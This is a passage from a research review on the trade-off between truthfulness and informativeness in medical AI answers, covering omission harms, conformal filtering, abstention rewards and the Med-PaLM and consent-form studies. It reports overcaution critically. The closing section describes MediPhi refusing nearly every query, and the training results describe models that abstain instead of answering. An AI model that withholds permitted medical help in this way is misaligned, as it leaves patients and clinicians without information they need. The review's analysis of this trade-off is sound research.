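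The alprazolam patient said in the question that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. All five of Claude Opus's graded answers repeated that stopping suddenly was dangerous, and *IatroBench* lists confirming this as a critical action for the case. An answer therefore earns credit for telling patients something they have just said. The confirmation has some value, since the patient had only read it somewhere, but much less than a tapering schedule would have had.

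### Who decides what an answer needs

The *K-QA* doctors agreed on the importance of each statement through discussion, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed working alone. Manes and colleagues report that pairs of physicians agreed 83.2% of the time on whether an answer implied or contradicted a statement, but that figure doesn't measure agreement on whether the statement belonged on the list.

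Researchers also disagree about how to define completeness. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, describe studies that define it as agreement with a reference answer and another that asks whether the reply addresses every part of the patient's question. They prefer a definition based on harm, under which an answer is incomplete if an omission could lead the patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. This definition requires an answer to include less. Their clinicians rated the severity of each omission, and they counted an answer with only mild omissions as complete.

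A list of criteria can also include more than a good answer would contain. DeLucia and colleagues took 1,281 questions from HealthBench, a large set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and had GPT-4.1 check the benchmark's "ideal" answers against those criteria. They counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of its criteria, and 77% of the ideal answers fell short. Either GPT-4.1 was too strict, or the clinicians had listed more than the writers of the ideal answers thought worth including.

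Two judges can agree that an answer is incomplete but disagree about what is missing. In an example about pregnancy, a clinician and an AI judge both called an answer incomplete. The clinician wanted advice to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the AI judge wanted warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. When the AI judges and clinicians in the study agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons matched fully only 24.6% of the time.

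The next decision is how much each item should count. If all items count equally, an answer that covers nine of ten scores 90%, even if the missing one is "go to an emergency department now". *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that a safety-critical omission should cap the whole score, so that minor content cannot make up for it. The review cites work by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered low-stakes administrative points well but often left out emergency escalation or warnings about unsuitable treatments.

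Weighting the items by importance may not be enough. DeLucia and colleagues compared HealthBench scores with and without the clinicians' weights and found them almost perfectly correlated (0.993). A cap, by contrast, can change the verdict on a single answer while barely moving the average.

### When leaving something out does harm

Patients can sometimes catch a false claim because another source contradicts it. DeLucia and colleagues point out that an omission gives no such signal. An answer that describes a drug's benefits accurately but leaves out a dangerous interaction looks complete, so the patient has no reason to look further. Omissions are also common. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors in three published audits of AI-written visit notes, though these figures don't show how much the errors matter.

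In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the harm itself. They took 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case they listed possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital, which came to 4,249 in all.

Three physicians independently rated every action on a nine-point scale, which ran from actions that would harm the patient if carried out to actions that would harm the patient if omitted. For a simple urinary infection, for instance, a urine test and a standard antibiotic are appropriate, and opioids are not. A model's advice received an error for each harmful action it recommended and each needed action it left out. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had scored it as severe.

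In the first version of the study, from December 2025, the worst of the 31 models made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors but only about half of all harmful errors.

That 76.6% partly reflects which actions the cases offered, as well as how the models behaved. If a case has more actions that are dangerous to skip than actions that are dangerous to take, even careless advice will produce mostly omissions. Wu and colleagues tested a program that picked actions at random, and 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions, about 13 percentage points below the models' share. This doesn't make the models' omissions any less harmful.

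The team also scored a reference "model" that always offered reassurance and recommended nothing. It was less safe than every real model by the share of cases with a severe error (about 29%), but it made fewer severe errors in total than the two weakest models (29 against about 40).

Wu and colleagues found that safety was highest at moderate levels of "restraint", the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than of doubtful value. When they prompted GPT-5, which was already restrained, to recommend more freely, its advice became safer, but the same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe.

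They count a case as complete only if the advice includes every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm, which is stricter than measuring the share of items covered. The models gave complete advice in 28% to 67% of cases.

The list of options may make the models look better than they are. Eight language models suggested the options, which physicians then merged and checked, so the list could lack a needed action that none of the eight suggested. The advice was for doctors, and an omission does no harm if the doctor thinks of the missing step, but doctors can't be relied on to do so. Ten internists who worked through a subset of the cases without AI scored almost 16 percentage points lower on completeness than the average model.

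In a 2026 revision with newer models and changed scoring, omissions tended to make up a larger share of severe errors in models that performed worse overall. Wu and colleagues also checked whether long answers scored well simply by mentioning more, and found that penalising excess length barely changed the ranking of the models. They caution that the harm rates apply to their selected cases and do not estimate how often patients come to harm in practice.

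## Why a model can gain one at the expense of the other

A language model answering a medical question can usually make some claims that are nearly certain and others that are little better than guesses. The argument that it must trade truthfulness against informativeness has three premises:

1. Some of the claims the model could make are uncertain, and claims like them often turn out to be false.
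2. The model, or a program that checks its output, can tell to some extent which claims are uncertain. Leaving them out therefore raises the share of the remaining claims that are true.
3. Some of the uncertain claims are true, and the reader needs them.

If all three hold, leaving out the uncertain claims makes the text more truthful and less informative.

Suppose a model could make ten claims about a patient's new medicine, and the patient needs to know every one that is true. Their probabilities of being true are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. If the model makes all ten claims, the expected number of true ones is the sum of these probabilities, 7.91. The table shows what happens if it makes only the claims with probabilities above a cut-off.

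| Claims kept | Number kept | Expected true claims | Expected precision | Share of true claims retained | Chance that no kept claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 5 | 4.81 | 0.96 | 61% | 82% |
| Above 0.7 | 7 | 6.41 | 0.92 | 81% | 52% |
| All | 10 | 7.91 | 0.79 | 100% | 6% |

The strict cut-off removes five claims, of which an average of 3.1 are true and 1.9 are false. It removes more true claims than false ones because a claim with a probability of 0.85 or 0.75 is doubtful but usually true. Plotting precision against the share of true claims retained at every possible cut-off would give a curve, and changing the cut-off moves the model along it.

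### The effect of length

The last column of the table multiplies the probabilities of the kept claims, which assumes that the claims are independent, as did the earlier example of whole-answer scoring. If each of n independent claims is true with probability p, the chance that all are true is pⁿ. With p = 0.95, that is 0.77 for 5 claims and 0.36 for 20. For a 20-claim answer to have a 95% chance of containing no error, each claim would need a 99.7% chance of being true.

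If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, the expected share of true claims is 95% regardless of the answer's length. Length alone therefore lowers only whole-answer scores, which matters for a model such as Google's Med-PaLM, known for its longer answers. In practice, the share of true claims may fall too, because an answer that already includes all of the model's high-confidence claims can only get longer by adding lower-confidence ones.

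Real errors aren't always independent. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model summarise the hospital stays of 1,000 patients, in about ten claims each. GPT-4o judged that 11.2% of the claims conflicted with the evidence from the patient's record. If the errors were independent, about 70% of the summaries would contain at least one, but only 58.5% did. Errors therefore tended to cluster in the same summaries, as one would expect if a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong treatment and a wrong follow-up plan. A smaller model that checked the same summaries flagged only 1.9% of claims. If those errors were independent, 17.9% of summaries would contain at least one, which is close to the actual 17.8%.

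Claims also depend on one another for their meaning. If a filter removes "This drug can cause a rash" but keeps "Stop taking it if that happens", the patient doesn't know what to watch for. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a filter that must keep a set of claims that is both coherent and factual.

### When to answer and when to abstain

The simplest way to avoid error is to abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

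p − L(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). If an error costs as much as a correct answer earns (L = 1), the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. At L = 9 the threshold is 90%, and at L = 100 it is just over 99%. At L = 0, as on an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers, it should always guess. The same rule applies to a single claim within an answer, so the cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.7 in the table suit errors that cost 9 points and about 2.3 points.

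The rule treats abstaining as harmless, but going without an answer often harms a patient. If abstaining loses C points, answering is better when p > (L − C)/(1 + L). With L = 9, raising C from 0 to 4 lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%. A model that uses one threshold for every question will therefore abstain too often when a missing answer is dangerous, or answer too often when abstaining is safe.

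Telling a model how heavily wrong answers are penalized doesn't reliably make it answer accordingly. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models of the time mathematics and science questions, along with medical questions from MedQA, and told them that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 if it always abstains.

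Small open models sometimes abstain often for reasons other than the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of such models short factual questions and told them to answer only if their chance of being correct was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, also telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Moon notes that four frontier models in earlier work by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that never answered.

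### Removing doubtful claims

A separate program can apply the cut-off instead. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a method called conformal factuality, which chooses a cut-off that makes errors rare by a known amount. It works as follows:

1. Split each answer into claims and give every claim a confidence score. One way is to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how often the claim reappears.
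2. Take a set of answers whose claims people have already checked. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that would have removed all its false claims.
3. Sort these cut-offs and choose one that is high enough for the target share of answers. With 99 checked answers and a target of 90%, this is the 90th lowest.
4. Remove every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off from each new answer.

If the new questions come from the same mix as the checked ones, at least 90% of the filtered answers will contain no false claim. This is an average over all questions, so the rate may be lower for some topics. The method can always meet its target by raising the cut-off until nothing is left, because an empty answer counts as correct, as "I have no comment" does in TruthfulQA.

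Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies written by GPT-4. About 25% of the original biographies had no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, filtering raised the share without false claims by about 15 percentage points and removed only about 10% of the claims, so how much information is lost in making text more truthful depends heavily on the task.

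In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer more than 4,000 health questions, including those in *K-QA*. With a target of 90%, the original filtering method kept an average of only 24% of the claims. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5 gave the recommended age, the timing of the two doses and the advice that people need the vaccine only once in their lifetime. At the 90% target, the filter removed nearly all of this answer.

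Cherian and colleagues tried two ways to keep more claims. First, they combined several confidence scores, with weights learned from data, which raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. Second, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims and let the guarantee vary from question to question, which gave the filtered answers a stated 50% to 85% chance of being free of false claims. For the shingles question, a guarantee of 63% left almost the whole answer intact.

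These figures probably overstate how much information the method would remove now. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a model that makes fewer false claims needs less filtering. GPT-3.5 also graded the claims, and it counted any claim that the reference answer didn't support as false, even if it was true, which raised the cut-off.

More recent filters discard fewer true claims. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, combined the confidence scores of several models and kept substantially more claims with the same guarantee. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, relaxed the target instead. On medical questions, they limited the expected share of kept claims that are false, so one error in a long answer no longer counts as total failure. This limit is harder to guarantee because removing a true claim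 can raise that share. If one of four claims is false, removing a true one raises the share from a quarter to a third. Their method kept more of the true claims than earlier methods that control the same share.

The share of claims that survive a filter is a poor measure of informativeness because it counts every claim equally, although *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines informativeness this way. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead checked whether the remaining text contained enough correct information to answer the question. Under strict factuality targets it often didn't, because many answers were left empty or nearly empty. They also found that the factuality guarantee failed when new questions differed from those used to set the filter's cut-off. A hospital that set its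 cut-off using questions about common drugs could not rely on the guarantee for questions about rare diseases.

How a study reports empty answers also affects how good a filter looks. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested filtering on models that search for their own evidence. Stricter targets left fewer answers with any claims in them, but those answers were more often fully supported. Reporting only the support rate would hide the increase in empty answers.

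### Making claims vaguer

A model can also keep a claim but make it less specific. Mohri and Hashimoto use the example of Abraham Lincoln, who was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. A model that has low confidence in the farm can give only the town, or only the state if its confidence in the town is also low. Each less specific claim is implied by the more specific one, so it is at least as likely to be true.

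The clinical equivalent would be to replace "Stop your blood thinner 48 hours before the operation" with "Stop your blood thinner before the operation", and then with "Your blood thinner may need adjusting before the operation". Each version follows from the one before, but the patient needs the original to know when to take the last tablet.

Vagueness is harder to detect than omission because it doesn't change the number of claims. Each of the three sentences counts as one claim, and the vaguest is most likely to be marked true. A checklist would reveal the loss only if it required the 48 hours, not just a mention of the blood thinner.

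### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a wrong answer and an abstention get the same score, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing the score for abstaining, using a small Llama model that answered general factual questions with the help of retrieved documents. A correct answer always scored +1 and a wrong one −1.

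The method has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and both score −1, the model learns nothing from it. If abstaining scores 0 instead, the abstentions are above average and become more likely. Abstentions become less likely when the other answers in the group are correct, because they then score below average.

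The table shows the results on the main benchmark, with the share of correct answers calculated from the published figures. The second column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than not answering.

| Score for abstaining | Answer if more confident than | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
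| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Among the trained models, every increase in the score for abstaining reduced both wrong and correct answers, as the argument implies. The number of correct answers lost for each wrong answer avoided grew as the score rose. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 percentage points of wrong answers and 1.1 of correct ones, while raising it from 0 to +0.5 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 of correct ones.

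Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best score to give a model for abstaining. Their measure, which they call truthfulness, is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. It was 37.2 for the model trained with a score of 0, 34.7 with +0.5 and 30.8 with a negative score. But this measure gives wrong and correct answers equal weight. If a wrong answer counts more than about 1.7 times as much as a correct one, the model trained with +0.5 scores highest. Many medical errors are surely worse than that, so the finding shouldn't be applied to medicine without changing the weights.

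Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for errors instead, and also found that avoiding each additional error meant giving up more and more correct answers. They trained a small model on hard mathematics problems, with 0 points for abstaining. With no penalty, it got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered correct ones by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. Between penalties of 1 and 10, it gave up about seven correct answers for each error avoided, which is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a missed correct answer. They report the same pattern on medical exam questions, including a set that the model had not trained on. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every puzzle.

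These experiments used short answers that are either right or wrong. A clinical summary makes many claims, and a reward for fewer errors may teach the model to write shorter or vaguer summaries. Liu and colleagues designed a training method called VERI-DPO to prevent this. It trains the model on pairs of summaries of the same hospital records, making it more likely to write like the better summary in each pair and less likely to write like the worse one.

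The pairs came from eight summaries that the model wrote for each of 2,160 sets of record excerpts. A second model, the verifier, labelled each claim as supported by the record, contradicted by it or not addressed in it. A summary earned 1 point for each supported claim, lost 3 for each contradicted claim and lost 0.5 for each claim not addressed. It also earned 0.25 for each claim regardless of its label, up to 12 claims, and lost points for repetition and stock phrases.

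The 0.25-point bonus works like a penalty for leaving claims out. Without it, adding a claim that is either supported or contradicted would raise the expected score only if the claim had more than a 75% chance of being supported, which is the abstention rule's threshold for L = 3. The bonus lowers that threshold to 69%. The team also kept a pair of summaries only if their claim counts differed by at most six, so that the better one couldn't win just by containing far fewer claims. This left 1,513 pairs.

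The trained model improved on both qualities when it summarised the records of 20 new patients. In checks by GPT-4o, which was not used in training, the share of contradicted claims fell from 11.6% to 6.4%, and the average number of supported claims per summary rose from 12.0 to 14.6. The share of contradicted claims fell further in checks by the verifier used in training, from 10.7% to 1.9%, but this is to be expected because the model was trained to score well on that verifier. Two researchers in clinical text generation, neither of them a practising clinician, also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written which. In their 100 judgements, they preferred the trained model's summary 56 times to 18 for faithfulness and 47 to 20 for preserving important information.

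The gain was much smaller on the 1,000 patients from a later dataset. GPT-4o's rate of contradicted claims fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, and the number of claims barely changed.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus, the limit on the difference in claims or the penalties for repetition and stock phrases. Without these controls, the better summary in each pair had 1.6 fewer claims than the worse one on average. Compared with a matched version that kept all the controls, the resulting model wrote fewer supported claims (12.4 against 13.1), had a higher rate of contradicted claims (8.6% against 7.4%) and repeated itself about five times as much. The controls therefore helped, but this comparison isn't an example of the trade-off, because the model without them was less truthful as well as less informative.

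### How both can rise

Each premise of the argument can fail, and a model can then gain one quality without losing the other.

The first premise is that some claims are uncertain, and better knowledge or a reliable source reduces their number. Suppose the model in the ten-claim example could look up the five claims below 0.9 in a perfect reference work and drop the false ones. It would keep every true claim and about eight claims in total, with an expected precision of about 0.98. The strict cut-off did worse on both measures, with a precision of 0.96 and only 61% of the true claims kept.

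Real sources are less reliable, but they help. In their study of filtering, Chen, Chen and colleagues found that giving models a reference text made their answers more likely to contain enough correct information at every model size they tested, before any filtering. With a good reference, a small model wrote biographies of little-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

A model with better information may answer more questions rather than make fewer errors. Averaged over the four benchmarks in *TruthRL*, retrieval raised the trained Llama model's correct answers from 31.0% to 44.4% and reduced its wrong ones from 20.5% to 18.8%. With retrieval, a Qwen model trained the same way doubled its correct answers, from 18.6% to 37.6%, but its wrong ones also rose, from 12.9% to 14.6%, because it abstained less often. The Qwen model's curve still improved, since the share of its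 attempted answers that were wrong fell from 41% to 28%.

The second premise is that the model's confidence partly predicts which claims are true. If it didn't, removing five of the ten claims would, on average, halve the number of true claims and leave the expected precision at 0.79, so the text would lose information without becoming more accurate. If confidence predicted truth perfectly, the model could remove only the false claims and lose no true ones. The trade-off exists between these extremes, and it gets milder as confidence becomes a better predictor.

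Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, improved only this part. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it to judge whether each answer was correct. On trivia questions, the system went from answering 20.2% to answering 30.9%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. That is about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions, with no increase in wrong ones. The improvement didn't fully carry over to a second set of questions, where the system still scored worse than one that never answered.

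Some of the loss of informativeness in earlier work came from poor methods. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) compares helpfulness and truthfulness to the two ends of a seesaw, but its results show that a better method can reduce the trade-off. An existing method that teaches models to abstain on questions they can't answer cut a Llama model's correct answers on trivia questions from 68.4% to 26.3%. An and Xu's method has the model answer each question ten times and rewards it for saying "sure" only when at least half of the answers agree. With this method, the model still answered 61.7% of the questions correctly, and it was also better at abstaining on those the original model had got wrong.

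The third premise is that the reader needs some of the claims the model leaves out. If the doubtful claims are trivia, such as the year a drug went on sale, the patient loses nothing when the model omits them. A model can also keep a needed claim and state how likely it is to be true. "This is probably a side effect of the new tablet, but it could be an infection" is more informative than leaving the claim out, and is truthful if "probably" is justified.

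The trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness applies to a single model with fixed sources and a fixed ability to predict which of its answers are correct. A newer model will probably do better than an older one on both qualities, but that doesn't show that the newer model has no trade-off. To test for one, researchers need to make the same model more or less cautious and measure both qualities each time.

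## Medical evidence for and against the trade-off

Few medical studies vary how cautious a model is and then have physicians rate its answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Cherian and colleagues came close by filtering GPT-3.5's health answers, but a language model rather than physicians graded the claims. Most rating studies compare different writers, such as a model and a group of physicians, or two models from different companies. These comparisons can hide a trade-off or misstate its size.

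Suppose there are two models, A and B, and B knows more medicine. Each can write either cautious answers or full ones, with these invented results:

| | Claims that are true | Needed content included |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, cautious | 90% | 50% |
| Model A, full | 80% | 70% |
| Model B, cautious | 96% | 70% |
| Model B, full | 88% | 85% |

Both models have a trade-off, since each becomes less accurate as it writes more. But a study that compares their full answers will find B more accurate and more informative, and its readers may conclude that there is no trade-off. A study that compares A's cautious answers with B's full ones will find an apparent trade-off but underestimate its size, because B's full answers are 2 percentage points less accurate than A's cautious answers but 8 points less accurate than B's own cautious answers.

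A hospital choosing between two systems needs comparisons of this kind. To decide how cautious the system it chooses should be, it needs results from that system at several levels of caution.

### Med-PaLM before and after tuning

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, came close to testing a single system. They built Med-PaLM from Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Clinicians wrote exemplary answers to questions from the public, and the team used 40 of these to train a "soft prompt", a string of 1.84 million numbers that works like a written instruction placed before every question. The original parameters stayed the same.

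The test used 140 other questions, such as "How serious is hepatitis A?" Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians each answered all of them. Nine clinicians in the US, the UK and India then rated the answers, one clinician per answer, without knowing who or what had written them. Among other things, they noted whether an answer left out content it should have included or contained content it shouldn't have, and how much this mattered clinically.

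| Share of answers with the problem | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing important content | 47.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Missing content of great clinical significance | 19.6% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content of great clinical significance | 8.3% | 10.7% | 0% |

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues suggest that tuning taught the model to write much more detailed answers, which left out less but had more room for mistakes. If so, this is a medical example of the trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness, seen in two nearly identical versions of one system.

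The ratings firmly support only half of that explanation. The paper gives each percentage with a margin that matches its standard error, a measure of how much the figure would vary by chance if the team repeated the study with new questions. The standard error of a difference between two percentages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Using the shares of answers *without* each problem, the two changes, measured in standard errors, are:

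Missing content: (84.7 − 52.4) / √(3.0² + 4.2²) = 32.3 / 5.2 ≈ 6

Incorrect content: (83.9 − 81.3) / √(2.9² + 3.2²) = 2.6 / 4.3 ≈ 0.6

Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they treat it as real. The gain in completeness is far larger than that, but the loss of accuracy, about four answers out of 140, is smaller. The true change in the share of answers with incorrect content could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 11. A study of this size would reliably detect only a rise of about 12 points or more, so it also can't show that the answers became more complete without adding errors.

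This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models answered the same questions. A paired analysis could give a smaller standard error, but the loss would become significant only if the models made mistakes on almost exactly the same questions. The calculation also ignores differences in strictness among the nine clinicians, and accounting for them would make the result less certain.

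Other ratings in the same study suggest that tuning made the answers more truthful. The share that agreed with scientific consensus rose from 61.9% to 92.6%, a change of about six standard errors. The share with signs of incorrectly recalled knowledge fell from 23.1% to 16.9%, although that difference could be due to chance. None of these ratings measures only truthfulness, because an answer can fail to match the consensus by saying too little, and "inappropriate" content can be true. But anyone who cites the rise from 16.1% to 18.7% as evidence that more complete answers are less truthful should also cite the much larger improvement in agreement with consensus.

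The clinicians' answers show that an answer can include most of the important content with few errors. Their answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content far less often than Med-PaLM's (a difference of about five standard errors) and missed important content about as often.

Raters found some of the clinicians' answers incomplete. Asked how to stop diarrhoea, a clinician recommended fluids and small, light meals, and warned against taking the anti-diarrhoea drug Imodium for an infection. Med-PaLM's longer answer added advice on replacing lost salts and on when to see a doctor, but didn't mention Imodium.

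### Withholding doubtful exam answers

The same paper includes a cleaner test within one system, though on exam questions. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues had Flan-PaLM answer each MedQA question 41 times and measured its confidence by the number of matching answers. When they withheld the 45% of answers with the lowest confidence, 82.5% of the rest were correct.

When it had to answer every question, Flan-PaLM got 67.6% right, in a separate run with 11 repetitions instead of 41. The table uses that figure to estimate the effect of withholding answers per 100 questions.

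| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| Withhold the least confident 45% | 45 | 10 | 45 |

By not answering some questions, the model avoided about 23 wrong answers but lost about 22 correct ones. This trade-off is roughly even if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

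This is a real trade-off within one model. A newer model would get far fewer answers wrong on this exam, so it would gain less from withholding answers. The test is also weak evidence about prose, where a model can drop one doubtful claim and keep the rest of the answer.

### Med-PaLM 2 and physicians

Within months, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, tested Med-PaLM 2, a successor built on a newer base model. Physicians compared its answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers written by other physicians, who had no time limit and could use reference works. For each question, a rater saw the two answers in random order, without being told who or what had written them, and chose between them or declared a tie on each of nine axes.

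The raters preferred Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the nine axes, but they found inaccurate or irrelevant information more often in its answers. The table shows this last axis and two of the others.

| Which answer... | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| omits more important information? | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| contains more inaccurate or irrelevant information? | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
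| better reflects medical consensus? | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |

With over a thousand questions, each of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance, so the first two rows are stronger evidence than the original Med-PaLM study that fuller answers also contain more that shouldn't be there. However, the second row counts irrelevant content together with false content, so a padded answer could lose on it even if everything in it were true. The third row is again evidence against the trade-off, since raters chose the model's answer as better reflecting medical consensus far more often than they chose the physician's.

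Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians are also different writers, so comparing their answers can't show whether the model would have made fewer errors if it had written less, or whether the physicians would have made more if they had written as much.

Singhal, Tu and colleagues also compared Med-PaLM 2 with the original Med-PaLM, and here the fuller answers had no more errors. Raters judged that the older model's answer left out more of the important information in 42.7% of pairs, and the newer model's in 14.0%. They judged that the older model's answer contained more inaccurate or irrelevant information in 21.5% of pairs, and the newer model's in 18.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

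Med-PaLM 2 clearly improved on both qualities on 240 questions designed to provoke harmful or biased answers. The share of ratings with no important content marked missing rose from 61.4% to 80.8%, and the share with nothing marked inaccurate or irrelevant rose from 65.1% to 84.7%. This comparison is like the one between model A's full answers and model B's in the invented example. Med-PaLM 2 had a stronger base model and more medical training, so it could improve on both qualities even if each model had its own trade-off between them.

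### Consent forms with more content and more inventions

The strongest recent evidence for the trade-off comes from the consent-form study described earlier, which Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) carried out at Beijing Tongren Hospital. The patients had rheumatic diseases and were starting targeted drugs, which act on specific parts of the disease process and can have serious side effects. The team took five consecutive patients for each of 14 drugs, 70 in total, and retrieved the consent text each patient's physician had written in 2025.

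They then had DeepSeek-V4-pro, a Chinese model, write its own version of each form, using information from the same patient's records up to the day before the form was signed. The hospital's template and the model's prompt required the same content: the aims and expected benefits of treatment, its risks, who should not have it, the consequences of refusing or delaying it, and the alternatives.

The three blinded rheumatologists read and scored the texts one at a time, in random order, and could check each text against the patient's details. Separately, two other physicians checked every clinical statement against the patient's record, and a third physician settled their disagreements.

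The model's median quality score was 60, against 50 for the physicians, and nearly all of that lead came from content. After adjustment for differences between cases and raters, the model led by 9.95 points, of which 9.4 came from benefits, risks and alternatives, at about 3 points each. The physicians' median score for alternatives was 1, against the model's 5.

The statement-by-statement check gave a different picture:

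| Texts with at least one | Model | Physicians | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 19 (27.1%) | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Inaccuracy | 7 (10.0%) | 5 (7.1%) | 0.77 |
| Omission | 6 (8.6%) | 14 (20.0%) | 0.23 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups of texts were alike, and the adjustment accounts for the three comparisons. Only the difference in hallucinations is statistically significant. Most inaccuracies misstated something in the record, while most hallucinations were inferences that the model stated as facts about the patient, though the record did not support them.

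The physicians' texts had more than twice as many omissions as the model's, but with only 70 pairs, the difference could be due to chance. Most of the omissions were details such as an earlier diagnosis or a risk factor specific to the patient. The rheumatologists' scores are therefore the firm evidence that the model's texts were more complete, while the other physicians' checks firmly support the finding that they were less faithful.

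The rheumatologists' scores alone would have shown a gain in completeness and no clear loss. The rheumatologists gave both groups of texts a median of 4 for source fidelity, and the model's average was only 0.11 points lower, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Although they had the patients' details, their scores barely reflected a problem that the other physicians found in more than a quarter of the model's texts.

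One limit on what we can conclude about the trade-off is that the hallucinations were statements the patient's record didn't support, and some may still have been true of the patient. Xie, Gao and colleagues describe them as medically plausible. They are still unacceptable on a consent form, where a patient may agree to treatment on the basis of something nobody has established.

Second, the added content and the hallucinations may be largely unrelated. Listing alternatives to a drug mostly requires general medical knowledge, but the hallucinations were claims about individual patients. A model might be able to list the alternatives just as fully without inventing anything about the patient. Xie, Gao and colleagues recommend writing "information not provided" where the record lacks information, instead of filling the gap. Running the same 70 cases with that instruction would show whether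 the model's fuller coverage depends on its unsupported claims.

### A model that refused almost everything

The extreme case of the trade-off is a model that says nothing, and one medical model came close to this. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 models would accept false medical statements. They used more than 3.4 million queries based on health myths from Reddit, invented cases, and real discharge letters in which doctors had inserted a false recommendation, such as drinking a glass of cold milk every day to soothe the oesophagus.

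In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the falsehoods, while some models, including the small Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a model trained for medicine, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every query. Judged only by this measure, it was the best of the 20 models, although a doctor could learn almost nothing from it.

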